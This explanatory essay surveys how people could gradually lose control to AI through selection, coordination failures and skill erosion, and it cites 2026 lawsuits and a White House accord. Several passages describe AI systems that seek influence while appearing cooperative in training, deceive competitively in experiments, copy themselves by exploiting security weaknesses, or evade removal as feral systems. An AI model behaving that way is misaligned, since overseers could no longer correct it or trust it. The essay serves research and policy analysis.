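Suppose one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has all the lawful options and some unlawful ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Or suppose a firm can easily switch off one of its AI systems, but its daily work would stop without another. The firm is more likely to keep the system it cannot easily remove. After many such choices, most systems in use might be hard to switch off, even if nobody intended that.

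Animals evolve to help others when they are helping relatives or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from AI systems that surpassed them at everything, because people would not be related to the systems and would have little to offer them. AI systems could also evolve much faster than animals, since a new generation might take minutes.

### Systems, firms and ideas

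The selection account can apply to firms and ideas as well as to AI systems. Selection acts on firms if those that delegate more decisions to AI make more money, expand and attract imitators. It acts on ideas if a belief such as "human review is a waste of time" spreads faster than its opposite.

These processes can favour different things. Customers might choose only honest and obedient AI systems, and those traits could be why the firms that delegate most to AI outgrow the rest. People would then make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions, even though selection had made the AI systems more obedient.

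### How a growth advantage adds up

Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose their place to those who give in. The faster those who give in grow relative to those who resist, the sooner this happens.

Suppose that firms that delegate heavily to AI start with 1% of a market, and that all the other firms together grow by 3% a year. If the delegators grow by a fraction *g* a year, then after *t* years the ratio of their sales to everyone else's is

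(1/99) × ((1 + *g*) / 1.03)^*t*.

The delegators have half the market when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when *t* = ln 99 / ln((1 + *g*) / 1.03). This takes about 476 years at 4% growth, 97 years at 8% and 20 years at 30%, so a small error in estimating the advantage can change the forecast by centuries.

The other firms grow steadily throughout this example. In the 8% case, they are almost 18 times their original size by the time they have lost half the market. In the 30% case, they have grown by about 80% after 20 years and have more than tripled after 40, when their market share is below 1%. If the firms that kept people in charge grew this way, people's loss of influence would be relative, at least at first.

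The other firms' decline might not stay relative. For the 30% case to continue for 40 years, the market would have to grow to more than 360 times its original size. If it could not, the delegators could keep growing at that rate only by taking customers from the other firms, whose sales would then fall in absolute terms too.

The change is also hard to see early on. Biologists describe how a trait spreads with the Price equation. When firms keep their type from year to year, it implies that the delegators' share *p* changes each year by

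*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in growth rates) / (average growth factor).

In the 8% case, the delegators' market share grows by about 0.05 percentage points in the first year and by about 1.2 points a year once they have half the market. After ten years they would have only 1.6% of the market, and an economist surveying the industry might reasonably conclude that little was happening.

Real firms would not keep to these fixed rates. Some would copy the delegators, spreading delegation faster than the formula predicts. Or the delegators might suffer expensive failures and lose their advantage. Nobody has measured the long-run advantage of firms that delegate heavily, so the 97 and 20 years illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

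Tom Davidson makes a similar complaint in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questioning how strong the pressure to compete is. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would know they were about to lose control and would have strong selfish reasons to stop. This is a better objection to the claim that everyone will lose control than to the claim that most people will, since the leaders might protect only themselves.

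### Influence that looks like good service

Selection can also happen before an AI system reaches any market. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano tells a story in two parts, one about goals that are easy to measure and the other about AI systems that seek influence.

Developers train an AI system by trying many variations of its behaviour and keeping those that score well. Suppose one variation does a task because that is its goal, while another has a different goal and seeks influence as a means to it. If the influence-seeking variation understands its situation well enough, it will do the task well too, because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Both variations then get the same scores, so the scores give developers no reason to remove the influence-seeking one.

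Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because a great many goals would make influence useful and the developers intended only one goal. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence in this way.

Removing such systems could be difficult. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Tests work only while the testers understand something that the system does not. If the systems become too sophisticated for people to test, developers will need AI testers, which may also seek influence.

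At first, influence-seeking systems would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Christiano expects the worst outcome to begin with a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. But people could also lose control without any visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces do not carry it out.

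In this story, the selection can take place inside one laboratory, so a company with no rivals could have the same problem. Unlike the growth calculation, the story depends on AI systems having goals that their developers did not intend.

### Are AI systems more like dogs or lions?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet selection has made many kinds of dog less selfish, because people have bred them to be gentle and obedient and often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding.

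The philosophers Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and they go feral if they escape that control. They regard AI systems as domesticated because developers choose which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting. But the systems' behaviour would then reflect what their breeders wanted.

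*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and flattering rather than domineering. On this view, the danger is that AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with farm animals less comforting. Breeders chose traits that did not help animals escape human control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their April 2026 paper.

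Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. However good it gets, it has no way to influence who uses or deletes it, whereas an agent with access to email, money and computer code has ways to do so.

Another dispute is about how many breeders there are. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that even if a developer selects for obedience, a social media platform might later select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for whatever gets past security. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will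 end up alike. This argument depends on breeders wanting different things, so it is less reassuring if most of them want profit and the same behaviour happens to be profitable.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and no practical amount of testing can rule out rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which language models did so by exploiting security weaknesses. They do not regard these cases as evolution, but a system that can copy itself could begin to evolve without human control.

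Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and agrees that they would be hard to eradicate. Any measure that removed most of them would leave the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. But computer viruses have not had general intelligence, so their record is weak evidence of how a contest with highly capable AI would go.

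Evolution can produce cooperation as well as selfishness, even without a breeder. The ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that parasites soon appeared, followed by programs immune to them, and that some programs later cooperated.

Boudry and Friederich are right that selection alone does not make AI systems selfish, because the outcome depends on which traits succeed. But their objection does not apply to selection among firms, since a firm that delegates everything to an obedient system may still outgrow one that delegates less.

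### Experiments with competing models

Selfish or dishonest AI systems can spread as Hendrycks fears only if they do better than honest ones in the settings where people use them. Boudry wrote in 2026 that current reports of deceptive AI do not show this. Evidence of Darwinian selection would need to show deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations and passing the trait on. Two recent studies come closer to this than isolated reports of an AI system lying do.

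*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, votes and attention on social media. The models became modestly more successful. They also became disproportionately more deceptive, produced more disinformation and populist rhetoric, and more often encouraged harmful behaviour, even when they were instructed to stay truthful. The gains in simulation carried over to human audiences.

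In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six language-model agents revised their own strategies across 50 competitive scenarios. When the researchers did not steer these revisions, the agents drifted towards deception, even where they could have succeeded honestly. An agent could win bids through deception without getting better at the work. The agents also increasingly justified their deception or played it down.

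Both studies support the claim that competition can favour dishonesty. They do not show that it favours AI systems that seek their own survival, because the models lied to make sales or win bids. The researchers also set up the competition, so people were still the breeders in Boudry and Friederich's terms.

In real markets, developers also respond to bad behaviour. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition now pushes companies to build better-aligned models. Customers have reason to punish an AI that deceives them if they find out, but less reason to punish a sales agent that deceives somebody else on their behalf, which is closer to what these experiments tested.

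### Ideas that used to die out with their holders

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, which they define broadly enough to include recipes, religions and art. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, ideas have needed living people to pass them on, which has limited how harmful they could become.

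Cultures have had to keep people productive enough to survive, and that constraint will disappear if nobody needs human labour. In the past, a movement that taught its members to stop farming would have had to abandon the idea, live off other people or starve. If AI systems grow the food, defend the territory and produce the sermons, the movement can continue to grow even if its members do nothing useful. Davidson, who rejects much of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, agrees with this point.

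The old check was never quick or reliable. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread through propaganda and war. Its followers did terrible things to others, and millions of Germans, the people it was supposed to benefit, also died.

AI could also change which ideas spread and how quickly. If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what people read, ideas that AI can easily reproduce will have an advantage. AI can also try out far more versions of a conspiracy theory or an advertisement than people could. Kulveit and colleagues worry that societies will have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas, the way they slowly learned to recognise spam. *The sterile society* describes a narrower effect, in which the output of recommendation systems and chatbots may become more and more alike because they learn from what people click on and share.

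The title of *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) names a cultural process in which AI gradually takes over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they cannot tell that this has happened. AI does this by making more of what people read and watch, deciding what reaches them, and replacing other people as their conversation partners. Sahoo considers this more dangerous than economic loss, because people notice when they cannot find work but may not notice when their own values have changed.

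*Memetic Capture* is mostly argument. Its main example, which Kulveit and colleagues also use, is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers reported on them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

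Users deliberately drew Sydney out, journalists made it famous, and companies then altered their models to suppress it. This history does not support Sahoo's conclusion that the AI training loop, rather than people, spread the character. Sydney does show that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's through public text, but not that AI can sustain a harmful idea against people's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues say that the actual harm was small.

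Sahoo also proposes an index that could provide better evidence. It would combine how much widely consumed culture people produce, how many distribution decisions they make, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. A falling index would show that people were doing less of the cultural work, but not whether culture was serving them worse.

### Do people still choose their culture?

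Even if AI makes nearly all films, books and news, people who still pay for them could decide which succeed. Davidson points out that people have a strong instinct to stay alive, so a movement that favours human extinction should find few customers.

Davidson adds that people imitate those who are doing well. Someone who spends all day with an addictive chatbot will lose status and money, while people who choose better will prosper and attract imitators. Harmful culture would then be at a disadvantage even if nobody depended on human labour.

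This check requires people to see who is flourishing and why. It should work against a product that leaves its users visibly miserable, but it may not work against one that makes them feel successful, or one whose harms appear only after everybody has adopted it.

Davidson describes a version of this problem while trying to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In this scenario, about 20 companies build advanced AI systems, and hundreds more adapt and sell them. The systems do not seek power, but they are not fully honest, and using them brings a large competitive advantage. People want to feel good about how they make a living, so they come to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue its own aims and that the distant future does not matter. They buy AI systems that agree. People who want the truth can still get it, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of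 the economy shrinks.

In this account, competition changes what buyers ask for, and they get it. Davidson finds this account more convincing than expected but still considers a human power grab or power-seeking AI much more likely.

### Careful banks and fast ones

At the invented bank, the AI system approves loans in seconds. Suppose a rival insists that an officer review every application, so its customers wait two days and its costs are higher. The rival may treat unusual cases better. But if its lending grows by 3% a year while the automated banks' lending grows by 8%, its share of the market will steadily fall. Most borrowers will end up without human review, even though the rival never stopped offering it.

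Selection would also affect the lending software. If no bank can check its system's explanations, banks will renew contracts for the systems whose explanations satisfy boards and auditors, whether or not they are true. Meanwhile, the managers of the fastest-growing banks will train the next generation of bankers, who may learn that human review is old-fashioned.

A law can change which banks grow. If a rule reduced the automated banks' annual growth by five percentage points, they would grow no faster than the careful bank. A regulator could, for example, make banks compensate any applicant they turned down if no employee could justify the decision. The careful bank's officers would then save it money because they could justify its refusals.

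Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose a stricter remedy, which is to keep AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control, because any gap would favour the systems best able to reproduce through it. Such control would be difficult for models that anyone can download. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators first need a repeatable way to tell when an AI system can evolve enough to require such controls.

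Even the modest compensation rule could backfire. If the regulator accepted any plausible justification, banks would buy the systems that were best at producing them. To prevent this, the regulator would have to test the explanations against the system's decisions. If the explanation for a refusal was a missed payment, the regulator could submit the same application without the missed payment and see whether the decision changed.

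## The coordination account: delegation that each party would rather limit

The heads of every bank in a country could sincerely agree that handing all lending to AI would leave nobody able to challenge it, and each could still hand over their own bank's lending. Each bank pays for its own human review, but most of the benefit goes to others, and no bank can preserve human review across the industry by itself. This is a coordination failure, in which every party would prefer another available outcome but none gains by changing course alone.

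On the coordination account, people can foresee the loss of control, dislike it, calculate correctly and still bring it about, so warning them is not enough. But they do have a reason to accept a rule that binds everyone. Under selection, the loss of control can happen without anyone foreseeing it, and the winners may have no reason to accept such a rule.

### Ten banks and human review

Suppose ten banks use similar AI systems to decide loans, and each can pay officers to review the decisions. Review costs a bank $2 million a year. It gives each of the ten banks, including the one that pays, a benefit worth $0.5 million a year, because the officers find faults that the other systems share and because the public trusts lenders more. One bank's review therefore costs $2 million and produces $5 million in total benefits.

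If *k* banks review, each of them gets 0.5*k* − 2, and each of the others gets 0.5*k*.

| Banks that review | Result for a bank that reviews | Result for a bank that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | – |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When all ten banks review, each gets 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. A bank that stops saves 2 and loses the 0.5 it got from its own review, so it gains 1.5 and ends up with 4.5. The gain is the same however many of the others review, so every bank stops and gets 0. A bank that went back to reviewing alone would get −1.5, so none of them does, although all ten would prefer to be back at 3.

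An enforced penalty above 1.5 removes the incentive to drop review. If the penalty is 1.6, a bank that drops review gains 1.5 but pays 1.6, leaving it worse off by 0.1. All ten banks therefore keep their officers, nobody pays the penalty, and each bank gets 3. Each bank should vote for such a rule as long as it binds the others. If inspectors catch only one in four offenders, the penalty must be above 6.

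The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If review prevented enough bad loans to save each bank 2.5 of its own money, every bank would keep it without a rule. The coordination account applies only where a party that keeps control loses more than it gains by doing so.

### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asked who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His answer, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, was Moloch, a god to whom, according to the Bible, parents sacrificed their children. Alexander used Moloch as a metaphor for the system to show how little anyone is in charge of it.

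One of the essay's examples is an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. Everyone must also join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, including this one. The rules benefit nobody and all the citizens hate them, but they last because anyone who stops obeying is killed.

Most of the other examples involve competition. A clothing manufacturer might like to pay its workers more, but it would lose its customers to cheaper rivals unless they had to raise pay too. In this kind of trap, one competitor gives up something valuable to gain an advantage, and the others follow. They all end up in the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up.

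The essay combines coordination failure with selection. In one example, rats on a crowded island gradually stop making art because the rats that spend all their time looking for food are more likely to survive. This would happen even if no rat noticed. Countries in an arms race can see what is happening, and all of them would be better off with smaller armies. A treaty could therefore help the countries, but an agreement among the rats would not work unless someone controlled which rats bred.

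Alexander names four things that have limited the damage so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. Technology can weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation that treats its pickers badly will lose them, but this stops mattering once a robot can pick coffee. That leaves coordination, which for Alexander means an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments can supply both, but one strong enough to end every trap could become a tyranny.

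Alexander hopes for an eventual "Gardener", an entity that would optimise for human values and permanently defeat these forces. If the Gardener were an AI, people would escape the trap by giving up the control they were trying to keep.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That wouldn't be enough in the ten-bank game. A bank that counted each rival's gain at 5% of its own would value its review at 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.73, which is less than the cost of 2. For the review to be worth 2, the bank would have to count its rivals' gains at a third of its own. A little goodwill would have more effect if the bank also cared about its borrowers, because there are many more of them.

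### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In its story, several technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

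For a long time, this is good for people. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits against the companies fail because courts look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. In the end, the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

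Critch then changes who does what, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up with the web's transactions, and governments demand detailed reports from them. Some countries relax this requirement to attract companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose importance.

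Critch calls such a process robust because it continues when one part is disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times, but the group still heads to the same restaurant.

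It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. The ten-bank game has the same feature. A bank that restores review by itself loses 1.5, but if all ten restore it together, each gains 3. Critch recommends two kinds of remedy and considers both arguably necessary. Developers could build AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside. Societies could reduce the competitive pressure, or create ways of dealing with one another that reward cooperation more.

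The story is fiction, and its weakest step is from automation to harm. A fully automated company could still work for its shareholders, and it isn't obvious why this would make it slower than a company that didn't. If loyalty doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, competition gives it no reason to stop being loyal. The story is more convincing if keeping a company loyal requires people to understand its decisions, because the time this takes would put the company at a disadvantage.

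### When nobody is responsible

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the production web as an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which AI harms a society although no person or organisation is mainly accountable for it. In the paper's other five types of large-scale harm from AI, an identifiable group created the technology.

They give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case. Trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash was not a coordination failure in the strict sense, which would require the traders to have foreseen it and gone ahead anyway.

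Critch and Russell also imagine a free program that predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some of those rejected can't find work and steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests confirm its predictions. Each employer has avoided a risk and each police force has acted on the predictions, so the people whose lives they have ruined have nobody in particular to blame.

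Diffuse responsibility makes a coordination failure harder to repair. If all ten banks stop having officers review decisions and a shared fault leads them to refuse thousands of sound applicants, each can truthfully say that its own officers would have prevented only a small part of the harm. A court looking for one guilty bank may not find any. Critch and Russell therefore want rules for how the parties behave together, and compare this to food safety. A diner can't detect a trace of lead in one meal, but many such meals can damage a population's mental health, so regulators test the food.

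In the third of four steps in the analysis of the production web, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. Agreeing also requires greater sacrifices over time. In the best ending the analysis describes, people do shut the web down, but then suffer decades of hardship and possibly famine.

### Delegating to AI that people distrust

Krueger thinks that competition can lead people to keep delegating to AI systems they no longer trust, and compares such AI to the reckless detective in police films whose superiors can't do without him. In Krueger's view, AI is becoming so useful that people almost have to use it, even though it is insecure and sometimes schemes against its users in tests.

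In response to the argument that markets will favour trustworthy AI, Krueger says they would if trustworthiness were free, but that nobody can currently supply it at any price. Even an AI system that served its owner perfectly could harm other people.

Krueger's analogy is a button that pays $1,000,000 to whoever presses it. In one version, each press warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree, and in the other, each press has a 1% chance of destroying the world. If 100 people press the second button once each, the world has a 36.6% chance of surviving. If 99 of them are certain to press it, the hundredth could raise that chance to 37.0% by refusing, but would give up a million dollars. Everyone who expects the others to press faces the same choice, yet they might all pay to have somebody take the button away.

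The analogy leaves out failures that hurt the person who delegates. Klarna resumed hiring people after its AI customer service got worse, because the change was hurting Klarna itself. Distrust should slow delegation in cases like that. It will slow delegation much less when, for example, a bank keeps the savings and someone else is harmed by the bad decision.

### Shared resources that people have managed well

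People often solve coordination problems without a ruler, though the coordination account can sound as if they never do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades showing this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. According to the standard theory, each would take too much and ruin the resource unless the state took charge or someone divided it into private property. Many of these groups had instead made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries.

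The Swiss village of Törbel is one example. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half the fine, so he had a reason to look for violations. The rule was also easy to check because anyone could count the cows.

Ostrom found that the groups that lasted tended to share several features. They knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users had a say in the rules. Users, or people answerable to them, watched for violations. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Outside authorities let the group organise itself. Other groups lacked some of these features and failed, so Ostrom's work shows that people can escape the trap but doesn't show that they usually will.

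Some of these features would be hard to reproduce for AI. Ten banks in one country know who the others are, but nobody can list everyone who might run a model that anyone can download. Delegation is also harder to count than cows, because an officer who approves every answer without reading it looks the same on paper as one who checks them all. A workable rule would need something an inspector can observe, such as how often officers catch errors the inspector has planted.

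Talking also seems to help more than simple game theory implies. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments in which people who shared a resource did much better when they could discuss it repeatedly, even if nobody could enforce their agreements. However, the groups were small, played for small sums, and had no shareholders to answer to.

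### Few parties that meet often

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that coordination should be easy for the few people who run the leading states and AI companies, because governments can regulate the companies and all these parties will deal with one another repeatedly. In game theory, people who would cheat each other in a single encounter may cooperate if they expect to meet again, because cheating now loses them cooperation later.

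Suppose the ten banks play the game every year, and each keeps its officers until some bank drops review, after which they all drop it for good. A bank that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year, while one that breaks it gets 4.5 once and nothing afterwards. Let *d* be how much a bank values next year's profit compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which is at least 4.5 if *d* is a third or more. Almost any bank values future profit that much, so the agreement could last without a regulator.

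The promise is much more fragile if cheating is hard to see. If the others take *m* years to notice, the bank collects 4.5 in each of those years, and it does better by keeping the promise only if *d*^*m* is at least a third. With a delay of ten years, *d* has to be about 0.9. A manager who expects to leave in five years may have a lower *d*.

Cooperation also requires that the game continue. A party that thinks it can get so far ahead that the others will never catch up has no later rounds to worry about. Even in a game that never ends, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Universal cheating remains stable, since no bank gains by being the first to restore review.

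Davidson expects AI to give leaders truthful advice and help them coordinate. For instance, an AI inspector might read a company's private records and tell its rivals only whether the company had kept its word. In a single round of the ten-bank game, a truthful adviser would tell each bank to drop review, so AI would have to help through bargaining and checking rather than better forecasts. The parties would also have to trust the AI that did the checking, a problem that Davidson assumes developers have largely solved and Krueger assumes they haven't.

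The number of parties also depends on what they need to agree about. A handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, but many thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries decide what to delegate to them. Davidson's point is therefore strongest for agreements about what companies build and weaker for agreements about how others use AI systems, unless developers or governments set limits for all users at once.

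An agreement doesn't have to include every bank. Five of the ten could agree to keep review and get 0.5 each, which is better than 0, while the other five got 2.5 each without keeping review. But those other five could use the extra money to expand, and the agreement would then cover less and less of the market.

### A call to slow down, and a lawsuit

If the coordination account is right, companies that see a danger should be unwilling to stop alone but willing to stop together. Statements by AI companies and their staff in 2026 fit this closely. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

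On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argued that subscribers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they object to a public agreement to "pace the frontier".

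The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. In the ten-bank game, their position would let each bank keep its officers at a loss of 1.5 but forbid the ten banks from agreeing that they would all do so.

Antitrust law has a good reason for this suspicion, since banks that can agree about human review can also agree about interest rates, and borrowers have no say in what the banks agree. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that AI could spin out of human control if for-profit companies governed its safety through self-serving private agreements. But an argument based on what subscribers get for their money leaves out what everyone else might lose, much as the courts do in Critch's story.

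Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and questioned the motives of the industry leaders who made them. That suspicion has some basis, since a leading company may welcome a rule that keeps its rivals behind.

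The lawsuit shows that even talking about a joint slowdown carries a legal risk, and that the safest way to reach an agreement is through the government. It does not establish that the companies made an agreement, let alone an illegal one. Four executives supported the idea on the same day, but they did not say how much any of them would slow down, how the others would check, or what would happen to a company that cheated.

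### The White House accord

The government did arrange an agreement on 29 September, but it was not an agreement to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

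The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

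Six competitors therefore accepted the same list of duties and the same dates within about ten weeks of signing, which is evidence for Davidson's view that a few parties can agree when somebody brings them together. Auditors could also supply some of the monitoring that Ostrom's successful groups relied on. But a company can meet both deadlines and keep developing AI as fast as before. Keeping these promises is also much easier than slowing down, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies would accept a slowdown that hurt their business.

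The accord also contains no penalty. A company that broke its word might still suffer if customers left or the government responded with a law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Such a threat can work without being carried out. In the ten-bank game, if dropping review carries a one-in-ten chance of bringing on a rule that costs the bank 20, the expected penalty is 2, more than the 1.5 the bank would gain. But the threat has to be believable, and companies may doubt this one because the president had dismissed calls for regulation earlier that month.

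The leading American developers can clearly agree on procedures, but they have not yet shown that they can agree to a costly limit and enforce it. The accord also has no Chinese signatories, and it binds the companies that make AI but not those that use it, so a bank could replace all its loan officers with AI without violating it.

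## The skill-erosion account: people who can no longer do the work

Suppose a law does make all ten banks bring back human review. If the last loan officers left years ago and no bank has trained new ones, the banks can comply only by hiring reviewers who can't judge a loan themselves and approve whatever the AI system suggests.

The skill-erosion account rests on three claims:

1. People who hand a task to AI lose the ability to do it, or never acquire it.
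2. Without that ability, they can't tell when the AI is wrong, and they can't take over from it.
3. People who can neither check an AI system nor do without it don't control it, whatever authority they have on paper.

Researchers have tested the first claim on doctors, programmers and consultants, with mixed results. There is much less evidence for the other two, although the argument depends on them to show that losing skills leads to losing power.

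### From "The Machine Stops" to WALL-E

E. M. Forster described the whole process in "The Machine Stops", a short story from 1909. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Each of its engineers knows one part, and nobody understands the whole. When faults appear, people complain to a committee and then get used to them. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks down too, and the Machine stops without ever having rebelled. The people who depend on it die, and the only survivors are exiles who have learned to live on the surface.

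The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge found a milder form of the problem in real factories and aircraft. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) points out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they almost never get to practise.

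Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of the time relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. If a company installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell extended the worry to civilisation as a whole in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on what they know, because each generation had to learn it again or lose it. If machines can hold that knowledge and run things with it, people have much less reason to learn it. Russell calls this the "WALL-E problem", after the 2008 Pixar film in which people on a spaceship ride in floating chairs while machines do everything for them.

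In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose control to AI even if it always acted in their best interests. Krook assumes that people have autonomy and that nothing could compensate them for losing it. In Krook's scenario, AI becomes smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and people hand it decisions until deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse. Institutions come to prefer the AI's faster and better decisions and resist human ones. Humanity ends up in something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a court lets a guardian run the life of someone it considers incapable of doing so.

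Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her case shows how disempowering a conservatorship can be, but it fits the skill-erosion account poorly. Spears toured the world during those years, so she lost control of her life while keeping her skills. She also eventually got out by asking a court, an option humanity would not have.

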